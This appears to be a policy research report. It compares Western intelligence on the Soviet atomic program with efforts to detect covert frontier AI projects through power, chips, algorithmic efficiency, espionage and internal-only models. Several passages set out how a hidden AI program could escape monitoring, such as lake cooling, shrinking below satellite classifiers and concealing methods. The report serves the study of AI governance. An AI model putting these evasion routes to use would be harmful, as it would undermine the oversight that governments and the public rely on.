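The Soviet program employed about 600,000 people in all, by estimates that Wellerstein cites. Its most sensitive work took place in ten closed cities, which Bukharin describes in *The Cold War Atomic Intelligence Game, 1945–70*. The government established them between 1946 and 1957, mostly in the Urals and western Siberia, and left them off maps. Each took the name of another town and a number, such as Chelyabinsk-40. Sarov, where scientists designed warheads, covered 232 square kilometers inside a double fence. In a zone outside the fence, residents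 needed permits, and nobody else could stay overnight or pick mushrooms.

At least 15 prison camps supplied labor to build the cities. State security avoided prisoners due for release within three years, sent those it used to remote camps when the work was done, and let none of them return to central Russia until 1955. Soldiers who worked on construction signed 25-year nondisclosure agreements. Inside the cities, censors read all the mail, and employees who spent their vacations behind the fence earned a bonus of half a month's pay. At the main plutonium plant, only the director knew the production plan, and his staff made only one copy of each document. A modern government could impose some of these rules on an AI program, but a company could not.

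The planners also worried that steam from cooling would reveal the site. In November 1945 Igor Kurchatov, the program's scientific director, asked the secret police chief Lavrentiy Beria to move the planned plutonium complex to the shore of Lake Kyzyltash. At the original site it would have needed cooling towers, and their steam would have been conspicuous, especially in winter. The lake could absorb the heat without producing steam. Someone had objected that the lake would be a landmark for enemy aircraft, but Kurchatov replied that the area was full of lakes of a similar shape. Beria's committee moved the complex. The owner of a secret data center could also use a lake for cooling, which would leave analysts with fewer cooling towers from which to estimate its power.

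These measures did not hide the largest plants for long. Bukharin finds that by 1965 US intelligence had identified every center that produced plutonium or enriched uranium. It may have missed institutes and factories in Moscow and other open cities that made non-nuclear parts for warheads, because they looked like ordinary ones.

### Calcium from Bitterfeld

One of the first good clues to the Soviet atomic program was a Soviet order for an ordinary metal, calcium. In December 1946 a chemical engineer from Bitterfeld, in East Germany, reported that his plant had begun making 500 kilograms of it a day. In *Chasing Bitterfeld Calcium*, Lowenhaupt explains how he and his colleagues investigated. He was then an analyst in the Manhattan Project's foreign intelligence section, which was about to move to the CIA's predecessor.

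They first looked for an innocent explanation. During the war, Bitterfeld had made about 5 tons of calcium a month for radio tubes and about 20 tons of calcium alloys for railroad bearings. The new order was for 30 tons of calcium a month, so pure that the plant would need to distill it. No German industry had ever wanted anything like that, and manufacturers in the United States made only 3 to 5 tons a year for non-atomic uses. Calcium of this purity could turn uranium compounds into metal for reactors, where even traces of boron would absorb neutrons and stop the chain reaction. An order like this would almost never appear without an atomic program, so it was extremely strong evidence of one.

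In July 1947 a source inside the plant supplied documents showing three rail cars of calcium on their way to Elektrostal, a town near Moscow. Intercepted letters had already shown that Nikolaus Riehl, a chemist who had made uranium metal for Germany's wartime program, was there. The analysts now knew the calcium was for making uranium metal, and they could estimate the scale of the work, since 30 tons of calcium was enough to make about 60 tons of the metal a month.

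The calcium implied two large reactors, but Western geologists believed that the Soviet Union had little uranium. The analysts' report of June 1947 credited it with 514 tons of uranium oxide in hand and 2,200 tons of uranium in reserves, which was not enough for two such reactors. The analysts trusted the geology and concluded that the program was going badly and had fuel for no more than a very small pilot reactor. They were wrong, and Lowenhaupt called his side's mistake hubris. The first Soviet research reactor had been running since Christmas Day 1946, and miners were already working deposits in the Urals that the geologists did not know about.

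The analysts missed a second clue in the calcium, which was purer than a heavy-water reactor needed. That purity suggested that the Soviets were building a graphite reactor. As late as 1951, the CIA was tracking Soviet heavy water without knowing that the program had chosen graphite reactors to make its plutonium, according to the Wilson Center's *The CIA and the Soviet Heavy Water Project*. German intelligence had been just as preoccupied with heavy water in 1945.

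### The forecast that failed

The CIA's forecasts of the first Soviet bomb got worse as evidence accumulated. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) lists them. In October 1946, analysts expected a bomb between 1950 and 1953. In December 1947, they were almost certain it would not come before 1951. By July 1948, they thought mid-1950 was the earliest possible date and mid-1953 the most probable. They repeated this forecast on August 24, 1949, five days before the Soviet Union tested its first bomb.

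The United States detected the first Soviet atomic test from its radioactive debris. According to the National Security Archive, the CIA's director, Roscoe Hillenkoetter, then denied that the agency had been surprised, because its estimate was off by only a few months. He was counting from the earliest date the CIA had thought a Soviet bomb possible, but the date it had thought most probable was nearly four years after the test.

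Steury blames several things besides the uranium estimate. The analysts based their timetable on the American project, but the Soviets had the Smyth Report, German specialists, stolen designs and the certainty that a bomb would work. Most of the analysts had also come from the sciences, and Steury thinks they may have been more comfortable with geological surveys than with reports from secret sources. The bomb was also not their main concern, and none of the roughly 80 formal estimates their office wrote between 1946 and 1949 was devoted to it.

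Access to secrets did not help people much in predicting the Soviet bomb either. Gordin's *How Long Until Armageddon?* finds that people who knew more classified information tended to expect it to take longer. Groves knew that the United States and its partners controlled 97 percent of the world's known uranium, and in November 1945 he told the Senate that the Soviets would probably need 15 to 20 years to build a bomb in complete secrecy. The physicists Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz, writing for the public in 1946, estimated five years. The shortage of ore slowed the Soviets, as Groves expected, but he had not allowed for how much Stalin would sacrifice to get around it.

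Gordin also notes that many people kept saying "five years" in 1945, 1947 and 1949, often meaning different things by it. One might mean a working reactor, another a first test or a stockpile. He sees the same problem in forecasts of artificial general intelligence, where companies hold much of the relevant information and nobody has agreed on what counts as success.

### Scientists, a fur hat and the U-2

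Over the next decade the analysts collected much better evidence. Some of it came from letters that the German scientists in the Soviet Union sent home, which Western intelligence read. Soviet censors had removed place names but let the writers describe the weather. British analysts compared these descriptions with weather maps and narrowed one group's location to a stretch of the Urals. They then compared one man's account of his train journey with the timetables, and the only plausible destination was near Kyshtym, the site of the main plutonium complex.

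Most of the scientists returned to East Germany in 1955, after a three-year "cooling-off" period away from secret work, and many then defected to the West. Riehl left when he learned he could not keep the money from his Stalin Prize. The defectors confirmed that the Soviets enriched uranium by gaseous diffusion, which forces uranium gas through porous barriers, and that the main plant was at Verkh Neyvinsk in the Urals. Lowenhaupt thought analysts could not have understood later aerial photographs of such plants without this information.

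Those photographs came from the U-2, a high-altitude spy plane. Lowenhaupt, who describes the work in *Mission to Birch Woods*, chose the plane's atomic targets in Siberia in 1957. The best images covered a strip only five miles wide, so he had to know where to look. For a suspected site near Tomsk, his best witness was a German prisoner of war, a tailor who had seen 12,000 convicts arrive to build something behind a fence. A fur hat from someone who had lived in Tomsk also carried traces of slightly enriched uranium. The plane flew over on August 21 and photographed a 40-square-mile complex, with reactors and an enrichment plant, in the place the tailor had described. On another flight, clouds hid the site near Krasnoyarsk.

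### The photograph of the Urals control room

Once analysts knew that an enrichment plant existed, they still had to estimate how much it could produce. The best guide was electricity, because a plant's output is directly proportional to the power it consumes. The Soviet government knew this too and classified almost everything about power in the Urals. In August 1958 Charles Reeves, a CIA engineer, showed Lowenhaupt a photograph from the July issue of *Ogonëk*, a popular Soviet magazine. It was of the control room in Sverdlovsk that managed the Urals grid, with a diagram of power stations, substations and lines on the wall. Censors had taped over the names and meters, and someone had cropped the edges.

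Lowenhaupt tells the story in *The Decryption of a Picture*. Reeves had once managed Boston's electricity from a similar room, but he had never seen a Soviet one. He did not know how much of the region the diagram covered, which way was north, or whether the dots stood for switches, transformers or generators.

Reeves first identified a long panel in the lower left corner. Its outgoing lines had the same arrangement as those of the Kama hydroelectric station, which he had seen in a Soviet trade journal. Other publications said that two 220-kilovolt lines ran from Kama to a substation serving Sverdlovsk, where they met a line from the south. By following these lines across the wall, Reeves could name several more panels. The one he took to be the South Urals power station showed eight generators, and the one for the Mid-Urals station showed five. A British delegation that visited both stations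 in 1957 had counted the same numbers. So the dots on that side of a panel did stand for generators, and south was on the right.

The rest took five months. Reeves recalled using 103 items from Soviet newspapers and technical journals, 11 reports from returned prisoners of war, 4 from visiting delegations and about 25 photographs. Unmanned American balloons carrying cameras had drifted across the Soviet Union, and some of their pictures showed the paths cut through forest for power lines. Lowenhaupt also mentions a less tightly cropped copy of the magazine picture, from which Reeves inferred that there was a 220-kilovolt substation at Verkh Neyvinsk.

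Some of the most useful clues came from the Soviets' own publicity. A book celebrating 40 years of electric power in the Urals gave the length of the first 220-kilovolt line from Nizhnyaya Tura "to Sverdlovsk" as 102 miles. Reeves measured that distance along the railroad and got only as far as Verkh Neyvinsk, where the line fed the enrichment plant. A balloon photograph recovered in Iceland showed that the route bypassed the industrial city in between, so the big power station at Nizhnyaya Tura existed to supply atomic sites.

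Reeves eventually counted seven 110-kilovolt lines and three 220-kilovolt lines into Verkh Neyvinsk, and he knew which generators supplied them. He concluded that the dots nearest the lines were switches, so he could not determine the power from the substations and had to calculate how it would flow through the network. In April 1959 he estimated the supply to Verkh Neyvinsk at 1,000 megawatts, plus or minus 15 percent. For the reactor at Kyshtym, he estimated 150 megawatts, plus or minus 30 percent.

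A U-2 photographed Verkh Neyvinsk that July. The substations looked much as Reeves had deduced. Detailed study of the images showed that his estimate was about 10 percent high, well inside his margin of error, so the plant was probably using a little over 900 megawatts. Clouds covered Kyshtym, so nobody could check the second figure the same way.

### Why one question was easier than the other

Reeves wanted to know how much power a known plant was using. The power had to reach the plant through existing lines and generators, and several kinds of evidence could confirm or rule out each one. If he misread a panel, the generator count or the length of a line would probably reveal the mistake. The forecasters of 1949 were trying to predict when an unseen program would succeed. They had to combine estimates of the ore supply, the start date of a reactor, the speed of plutonium production and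 the progress of bomb design. A large error in any one of these could make the forecast wrong, and nothing could reveal that until the test.

The comparison slightly overstates Reeves's achievement. He was working ten years later, with evidence nobody had in 1949, from defectors, former prisoners and balloons. His answer also came too late to serve as a warning, because the Soviet Union had already tested a bomb made with enriched uranium in 1951. He reached it nine months after the magazine came out, which is almost half the time it takes to build a large AI data center.

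### Atomic programs and frontier AI side by side

| | Manhattan Project | Soviet atomic program | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power at a major site | Oak Ridge: 269 MW (August 1945) | Verkh Neyvinsk: about 1,000 MW (1959 estimate) | New Carlisle: 1,037 MW of IT power (2026) |
| Cost | $1.89 billion by the end of 1945, or about $30 billion in 2012 dollars | No comparable figure | $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power (2026) |
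| Workforce | 125,310 at peak (June 1944) | About 600,000 in total | Perhaps 50 to 500 with full knowledge, plus over 1,000 builders per large site (2026) |
| Main sites | 3 (1942–45) | 10 closed cities (founded 1946–57) | One can be enough; Epoch AI lists 96 (December 2026) |
| Civilian look-alikes | Almost none | Few, such as a power station near Tomsk (1958) | 335 to 1,325 data centers above 10 MW (2023 estimate) |
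| Supplier concentration | US and partners held 97% of known uranium (1940s) | Relied on ore the West did not know about (from 1946) | TSMC makes almost all advanced logic (2026) |
| Shrinking footprint | Little time for it (1942–45) | Diffusion gave way to centrifuges (1957–64) | Tenfold less power per unit of compute at Google's Omaha site (2024–28, partly projected) |

The largest AI data centers now use about as much power as Verkh Neyvinsk did. That load stood out in the Urals because Reeves could see large substations that no city needed. Today, a site using that much power would be one of many commercial sites.

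Cost has changed in the same way. At its peak, the Manhattan Project took 0.4 percent of US gross domestic product. Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, calculated that the same share of today's economy would be $122 billion a year, and that the Apollo moon program's peak share would be $244 billion. They also projected that American companies would spend about $230 billion a year on AI hardware anyway, which puts ordinary business spending on the scale of a wartime national project.

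Berg and Ho mainly asked how much a government could achieve by pooling the country's AI compute. They estimated that by the end of 2027 such a project could have 27 million H100-equivalents and use 7.4 gigawatts. It could then do a training run of about 2 × 10²⁹ operations, roughly 10,000 times the size of GPT-4's. The power figure may be too low, because it appears to assume that servers draw only 40 percent of their rated power. At the 80 percent that Parshall considers typical, the project would use about 15 gigawatts.

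Berg and Ho left open how secret the project would be, but no one could hide the existence of a project that large. All the AI chips sold worldwide through 2025 totaled 20.2 million H100-equivalents, so companies and customers everywhere would notice that so many had gone to one buyer. A covert program would have to be much smaller.

AI's clearest advantage in secrecy is its workforce. The Manhattan Project needed tens of thousands of people to run its plants as well as to build them. A large data center might need a few hundred, and their jobs could be the same as those at a commercial site.

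The Soviets did have one good civilian look-alike for a weapons plant. At a 1958 conference in Geneva, they showed a film about a new atomic power station "somewhere in Siberia." *Somewhere in Siberia*, by Lowenhaupt, describes how analysts matched it to U-2 photographs of Tomsk. The Soviets claimed that the station turned 22 percent of its heat into electricity, but the number of cooling towers suggested about 15 percent. The fuel rods also resembled those at Hanford, where the United States made plutonium. The reactor was evidently there to make plutonium, with electricity as a by-product. Analysts could tell because a reactor designed for plutonium differs physically from one designed for power. A secret AI project can use the same chips and cooling as a commercial one, so its equipment may not reveal its purpose.

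Relying on the small number of AI chipmakers can lead analysts to the wrong conclusions, even though that concentration seems to make AI easier to monitor. Groves had an even tighter grip on uranium, and it misled the people who relied on it. An analyst who is sure that China cannot make enough chips might likewise dismiss good evidence of a large Chinese program. Export controls can also encourage a rival to make its own equipment. The United States restricted sales of vacuum pumps in April 1946, partly to slow the Soviet bomb. Lowenhaupt doubted that anyone could say how much this helped, but he was certain that it forced Soviet bloc industry to make more kinds of equipment for itself.

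### What a megawatt produces

Reeves's estimate was valuable because of a simple relationship:

enriched uranium per year = power × enriched uranium per megawatt-year

A plant of known design has a fixed efficiency, so doubling its power doubles its output. This method worked only partly for Soviet diffusion plants. Bukharin finds that by 1965 the CIA had reasonably accurate figures for the power going into them, but its estimates of their efficiency, and therefore of their output, were very uncertain because nobody could measure efficiency from outside the building.

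With AI, estimating the result from a site's power involves more unknowns. Suppose an analyst knows a site's power to within 15 percent. The type of chip could change its compute by a factor of 2.5, as at Huawei's Horinger campus. If one training run might use anything from a quarter of the chips to all of them, that is another factor of 4. Together, these allow a tenfold range in the size of the run, so the 15 percent uncertainty in power hardly matters.

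The analyst would still have to estimate capability from compute. No fixed rate connects the two, because training methods differ and some runs fail, and doubling the compute does not double capability in any agreed unit. A developer can also copy a finished model to any site with enough chips to run it, whereas a kilogram of enriched uranium can go into only one bomb.

The Soviet move to centrifuges at Verkh Neyvinsk is the closer parallel to AI. Gaseous diffusion uses a great deal of electricity. A centrifuge, which spins uranium gas so that the heavier isotope moves outward, needs far less for the same enrichment. Bukharin reports that a pilot centrifuge plant opened there in 1957, the year before *Ogonëk* published its photograph. The first part of a much larger plant was running by 1962, and all of it by 1964.

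That same year a US intelligence estimate called significant production by centrifuge unlikely, partly because the Soviet diffusion plants were so large. Lowenhaupt wrote in 1967 that the Soviets had never put the Germans' centrifuge work into practice. One hint that they had came from Gernot Zippe, an Austrian engineer who had worked on centrifuges in the Soviet Union and patented the design after he returned to the West. Soviet officials considered the design stolen but decided not to protest, to avoid revealing that they were using it.

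A change like this can make a good power estimate misleading. Suppose a 1,000-megawatt plant moves 100 megawatts to machines that enrich 20 times as much uranium per megawatt (an invented figure). If the old equipment does one unit of work per megawatt, it still does 900 units, and the new machines do 2,000. Total output has almost tripled, but an analyst who measured the power again would find no change.

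AI sites can change in the same way when an owner replaces old chips with new ones, but chip companies publish their products' efficiency, and analysts can try to track sales. Gains in algorithmic efficiency are harder to track and can be put to use faster. The Soviet Union had to build a new plant to benefit from centrifuges and took seven years to go from the pilot to full operation, while a developer that finds a better training method can use it on the chips it already has.

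## Algorithms and training methods that can be kept secret

An algorithmic secret is unpublished knowledge about how to build a better model. It might be an architecture, which is how a model's calculations are arranged, or a training recipe, which sets the order and details of the training steps. It might also be a data mixture, which is the set of texts a model learns from and their proportions, or a method of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for the attempts that succeed.

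Secret algorithms and training methods take up very little space. Dean (2025), in *Security Forecast*, a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario of how advanced AI might develop, defines a company's key insights from the past month as 10 kilobytes of text, or a few pages, and treats the loss of 1 kilobyte as a serious breach. An employee could memorize the method and leave with it, but to steal a finished model, a thief would have to copy about 2 terabytes of weights, the numbers that make up the model. Dean puts the difference at around a million times, but by his own figures 2 terabytes is two billion times as large as 1 kilobyte.

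A new method runs on existing chips, so adopting it requires no permits, deliveries or construction. It might change the pattern of a site's power use, but outsiders could not work out the method from that.

### Effective compute at a fixed site

Researchers combine hardware and methods into one quantity:

effective compute = physical compute × algorithmic efficiency

Suppose a site has 100,000 H100-equivalents, which need about 100 megawatts of IT power with chips of that generation. Its developer's methods start with an efficiency of 1 and become three times as efficient each year.

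| | Today | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical compute (H100-equivalents) | 100,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 1 | 3 | 9 |
| Effective compute (H100-equivalents) | 100,000 | 300,000 | 900,000 |
| IT power | 100 MW | 100 MW | 100 MW |

After two years the site can do what would take 900,000 H100s with today's methods. Reaching that level by adding more of the same chips would take another 800 megawatts, which would cost about $30 billion at Epoch AI's price per gigawatt. Satellite images would almost certainly show that much construction. The roof, cooling and electricity bill stay the same if the owner only improves its methods.

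*From AGI to ASI* (2026) estimates that effective compute at the frontier grows about tenfold a year, while the physical compute in the largest training runs grows about fourfold. The remaining factor of about 2.5 a year comes from better methods, which outsiders could not observe even if they counted every chip.

An owner could also use better methods to shrink the site. With efficiency gains of threefold a year, a model that needs 90 megawatts today would need 10 megawatts in two years. A site smaller than that might escape Clymer's satellite classifier. *The Closing Window* (2026), which examines how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, warns that dangerous training could eventually move to small clusters that nobody monitors. If a single consumer chip were enough for such training, limits on compute would be close to useless.

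### How fast efficiency is rising

The threefold figure, from a 2024 statistical study by Ho and colleagues, is at the low end of the published estimates. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reviews that study and later work. Anson Ho, who wrote the review, now favors a rate of about tenfold. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) instead uses the falling price of running open-weight models (those whose weights anyone can download) at a fixed score on a science test, after allowing for cheaper hardware. The highest figure is from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, which tracks the least training compute that any model has needed to reach a given level.

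| Estimate | Gain per year | Gain over two years |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 3× (95% interval 1.5× to 64×) | 9× |
| *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* | 3.2× (90% interval 1.5× to 6.8×) | 10× |
| Epoch AI, best guess | 10× (80% interval 2× to 50×) | 100× |
| MIRI | About 60× | About 3,600× |

The estimates vary so much partly because developers rarely disclose how much compute they used, and because benchmarks stop being useful once models get nearly everything right. Some comparisons give absurd results. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the training compute, a pace that would raise efficiency more than 200-million-fold in a year. The statistical studies also have problems. Ho's 2024 paper assumed that all developers were equally good at any given time, and Parker Whitfill argued that, because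 of this assumption, the true growth rate might be as low as a ninth of the paper's estimate.

These rates also mainly measure how quickly the compute needed to match existing models falls. A follower can match the leader partly by training on the leader's outputs, but this does not help anyone surpass the leader. Even if the tenfold rate is right, a hidden site might not be able to advance the frontier with a tenth of the compute.

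### Gains that depend on scale

A single multiplier may also be the wrong way to describe efficiency. Ho and colleagues had found that efficiency improved about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) tried to reproduce that gain by removing innovations from a small model and measuring how much extra compute it then needed. The innovations tested accounted for less than a tenfold gain. Others described in the literature multiplied that by less than ten, so the total gain at small scale was less than 100-fold.

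They think most of the rest depends on the size of the training run. They compared the Transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, with the older LSTM. By Epoch AI's reading of the results, the Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient in a run of 10¹⁵ operations and 26 times as efficient in a run of 3 × 10¹⁶. So with 30 times the physical compute, effective compute, measured against the LSTM, rose by:

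30 × (26 ÷ 6.3) = about 124 times

If other important methods behave this way, the owner of a small hidden site would gain much less from them than the owner of a large one.

The evidence for this is thin because the experiments used at most about 10¹⁸ operations, while the conclusions concern runs of 10²³, 100,000 times as many. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) calls for measuring efficiency at several scales, which would help settle the matter. Ho finds the scale argument fairly persuasive but suspects that better data also explains much of the progress. Capabilities rose in the year before his review though training compute grew little, and better data seems the more likely explanation.

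Better training data can leave a commercial trace, unlike a new architecture. OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data, and the supplier Surge AI had revenue of more than $1 billion. Suppliers know which skills their customers want their models to learn. A covert program could avoid using suppliers by generating its own data with existing models, though that would take compute.

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) found that methods have mattered less at the frontier than below it. In its analysis of 809 models, training compute explained 80 to 90 percent of performance at the frontier. Among smaller models, the most efficient developer got about 61 times as much out of its compute as the least efficient. But the paper had no direct data on secret methods. It attributed to each developer whatever performance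 its compute and release dates did not explain, which could include tuning for the benchmark. Its data also end in March 2025, when models trained to reason were still new. The results tentatively suggest that secret methods would help a modest hidden program more in reproducing older models than in overtaking the leaders.

### How long a method stays secret

OpenAI released the first versions of o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, in September 2024. It did not publish the training method, which turned out to be very valuable. Epoch AI found that early reasoning models were roughly ten times as efficient as their predecessors on some science and mathematics tests. It also found that the best score on its general index of capability has risen by 14 points a year since o1's release, compared with 6 for models without this training.

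In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model, and described how it had trained it. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculates that R1 was 130 days behind the best closed models when it came out. The first o1 models had appeared 130 days earlier, on September 12, 2024. R1 may also have needed only a tenth of o1's training compute, although Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) calls the figure for o1's compute a speculative guess.

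Those 130 days began when OpenAI put a product on sale, not when its researchers found the method. Competitors learned from the release that the approach worked. Epoch AI compares this to the four-minute mile, since other developers try much harder once they know something is possible. A small team of academics with limited public information came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. A covert program would release nothing, so rivals would get no such hint and its methods could stay secret for much longer than o1's did.

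By late 2026 the gap between closed and open-weight models was about three months. By Raschka's calculation, the best open-weight model on December 3, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, matched a score that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. On a different index, Epoch AI finds an average lag of four months since January 2026. *How far behind are open models?* found a gap of four to six months on public benchmarks, but eight to ten months on private ones, which developers cannot train for.

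A lag in scores is only indirect evidence about secrets, and it can mislead in either direction. A developer that knows exactly how its rival trained a model may still lag because it lacks chips. Another may match the rival's score without learning the secret, by using a different method or by training on the rival's outputs. The comparison also covers only released models, and the leaders may have reached the same scores earlier in private. Open-weight developers are not completely open either, since anyone who downloads a model can study its architecture but does not get the training data or the recipe.

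### How methods spread

Researchers who change employers take what they know with them, and those who stay also share information informally. Law360's *In AI Race, Trade Secret Suits Become Popular Safeguard* reports that AI companies are suing competitors and former employees, partly because they have few other legal protections for their technology. A covert program could hardly sue, because a lawsuit would reveal that it had technology to protect.

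Developers also publish methods voluntarily, and the large companies still follow the academic literature. This helps secret programs, which can use everyone else's discoveries without publishing their own.

A developer can also copy some of a model's abilities by training another model on its answers, which is usually called distillation. About 4 billion tokens (words or parts of words) were enough to pass on much of the reasoning skill of DeepSeek's R1. Smaller copies lose more of the original's ability: on one science test, R1 scored 71.5 percent, a copy with 32 billion parameters scored 62.1 percent, and one with 1.5 billion scored 33.8 percent. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on Claude's answers, and Epoch AI thinks MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens.

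Copying a model this way reproduces its abilities, but the training method can remain secret. Outsiders also can't easily tell how much a developer has copied. Moonshot says the improvement in its earlier K3 model came mainly from its own architecture. The Chinese opinion column *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* (佘, 2026) points out that K3.1 Pro improved again after American companies had strengthened their defenses against copying. That fits Moonshot's account, but Moonshot could also have got around the defenses or used answers it already had.

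Independent discovery is the only way a secret method can spread that no security measure can prevent. Researchers everywhere read the same papers and run into the same problems, so a rival may find the method without any leak.

A covert program avoids two of these risks by publishing nothing and keeping its model away from the public, but without customers it has no user feedback to train on. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that closed developers could pull ahead by training directly on such feedback.

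### Spies and office security

Two assessments in April 2025 concluded that American AI companies could not protect their methods from a determined state. One was *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025), for which the firm Gladstone AI interviewed more than 100 specialists, including current and former employees of the leading companies. The firm judged all of these companies "almost certainly CCP-penetrated," referring to the Chinese Communist Party. One researcher described a running joke that their company was the leading Chinese AI lab, because China was probably spying on everything it did. The firm found that security had improved since its previous report, but not enough.

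Much of that evidence is anonymous, and Gladstone redacted parts of the report, so readers cannot check the claim about every company. Some of the cases it cites are public, including one in which a former Google engineer stole AI trade secrets for Chinese firms.

Dean thought methods would be much harder to protect than weights. About 1,000 employees of a leading American company had broad access to them, and he suggested that a $5,000 bribe to an office cleaner might be enough to steal something important. He assumed that 0.5 percent of those employees were leaking secrets to the other side, roughly the rate of spying he attributes to the Manhattan Project's most important staff. If each employee's chance is independent, then for n employees:

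P(at least one spy) = 1 − 0.995ⁿ

This gives 99 percent for a group of 1,000, 63 percent for 200 and 22 percent for 50, so even a covert program that told only 50 people would not be safe.

Companies have become stricter since then. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) summarizes a *Financial Times* investigation published that November. OpenAI has hired from the CIA and installed turnstiles and "tented spaces" in its offices. Anthropic has recruited from the intelligence community to watch for threats among its staff, and it warns in its stock market filing of job applicants with false identities. At Meta, most employees cannot enter the building that houses the Superintelligence Lab.

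Recent incidents suggest that these measures help but leave gaps. On September 30, 2026, OpenAI found a recording device behind a conference room television, according to ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026). The FBI arrested one of the company's engineers, and prosecutors charged him with trying to intercept conversations. OpenAI said that he had planted the device only a few days earlier and that it had no sign he had taken weights or source code. The complaint does not explain why he wanted the recordings, but a few minutes of the right conversation could contain Dean's kilobyte. Earlier that month, security testers from the firm Hacktron AI used Claude to reach OpenAI's private code, according to International Business Times' *Hackers Used Anthropic's Claude to Break Into OpenAI* (2026).

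Espionage can also reveal that a secret program exists, though not necessarily to the government that most needs to know. Harris and Harris argue that China may at times know more about OpenAI's latest advances than the US government does, because American agencies do not spy on American companies.

### Testing new methods at scale

A secret method is worth little until its owner knows it works, and testing it can take a lot of compute. Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, has said that many innovations look good at small scale and then fail at large scale. Other methods work only at large scale. Reasoning training, for example, would probably have been wasted on a model as small as GPT-2. Developers therefore use most of their compute for experiments, according to Epoch AI. Even MiniMax and Zhipu AI, two Chinese developers that can learn from published work, spend much more on experiments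 than on final training runs. By this argument, developing a secret method leaves a trace, because it requires a large data center.

A small program working alone probably could not make up for its lack of compute with better methods. Epoch AI doubts that better methods can make up for having a tenth of the leaders' compute, and a hidden site might have far less than that. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents has about 1 percent of the compute at Colossus 2. If its methods improved threefold a year, it would need more than four years to match what Colossus 2 can do with today's methods. At tenfold a year, it would need about two. Both figures assume that better methods help a small site as much as a large one, and Colossus 2's owner would also be improving its own methods in the meantime.

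The need for computing power is much less likely to expose a secret method if the company or state developing it already runs large data centers openly. It can test the method there alongside its ordinary work, and nobody outside would see a difference.

Some methods also need less compute to test. A developer can download an open-weight model, for which someone else has already completed the first and often largest stage of training, and experiment only on the later stages. Improvements in training data may also depend less on scale, though Epoch AI considers that an open question. A spy can steal experimental results along with the method. A state that knew which of a rival's large tests had failed could avoid repeating them, and the data centers that ran those tests would be in the rival's country.

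## Models used only inside a company, and unpublished results

A finished model is a file, and its developer can use it for months without anyone outside noticing. At Dean's figure of 2 terabytes, the file would fit in the memory of 32 80-gigabyte H100s. Those chips fill four servers, which draw about 33 kilowatts in normal use, or about 0.3 percent of the power at a 10-megawatt site. A company that wanted to run thousands of copies at once would need many more chips, but it could take them from other work with perhaps little change in the site's total load.

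Outsiders tend to learn about an internal-only model from what its developer does with it, such as publishing a result or letting a customer try it, or from someone who knows about it.

### A model's existence, abilities and findings

A developer can hide that a model exists, what it can do, or what it has found, and often hides only some of these. In July 2026 Anthropic published two attacks found by Claude Mythos, one on a digital signature scheme called HAWK and the other on a weakened version of the AES cipher. Green (2026) pointed out in *Some thoughts about Anthropic’s new cryptanalysis results* that the model was still unreleased. Outsiders knew its name and two of its results, but most could not test it.

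A published result shows that a model exists and sets a minimum for its ability, but it doesn't show how many other problems the model failed to solve or how much compute and human help it needed. In its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), the Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of outside cryptographers, urges AI companies to share this kind of information, including what they tried, which systems resisted attack, and how much effort they spent on each.

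Even the developer may not know everything its model can do. In a joint statement with OpenAI in December, Anthropic (2026) said that the two companies test their models' cryptographic abilities before release partly to find out what those abilities are.

### Four cases from late 2026

| Finding | Model | When someone outside the developer knew | When the public knew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disproof of a conjecture in topology | Unnamed internal OpenAI model | No earlier date known | December 5 |
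| Results on lattice cryptography | Unreleased Claude model | November 16 | November 30 |
| Proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture | Non-public Anthropic model | Before November 6 | November 6 |
| Weaknesses in cryptography now in use | Unreleased Anthropic and OpenAI models | Summer | December 2, but only that they existed |

These dates give only minimum delays, because none of them is the date of discovery. For at least two weeks, only a limited group knew of the lattice results. Even if "summer" means the last day of summer, the public learned of the cryptographic weaknesses at least ten weeks after the government did.

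The topology result disproves the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. OpenAI's model proved that a space can match the ordinary four-dimensional sphere continuously but not smoothly. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026) reports that OpenAI released six papers, dated December 4, and a computer-checked proof of the main result. OpenAI finished the papers on that date, but the model may have found the proof days or months earlier. Outsiders already had reason to think OpenAI's models were strong at mathematics, because the company had released other major proofs that autumn. But they could not tell from those proofs which problem would be next.

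The Aaronson-Ambainis case is unusual because the public heard about the model from a customer. Physical Superintelligence (PSI), a startup, announced in *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) that its research system had found the proof while running "a non-public Anthropic model." The system produced a complete proof on the third day of its run. The theorem limits how much faster quantum computers can be on random inputs. PSI did not name the model, and Anthropic did not answer Business Insider's request for comment, according to 凤凰网's *PSI称用Anthropic未公开模型3天证明量子计算重要猜想* (2026).

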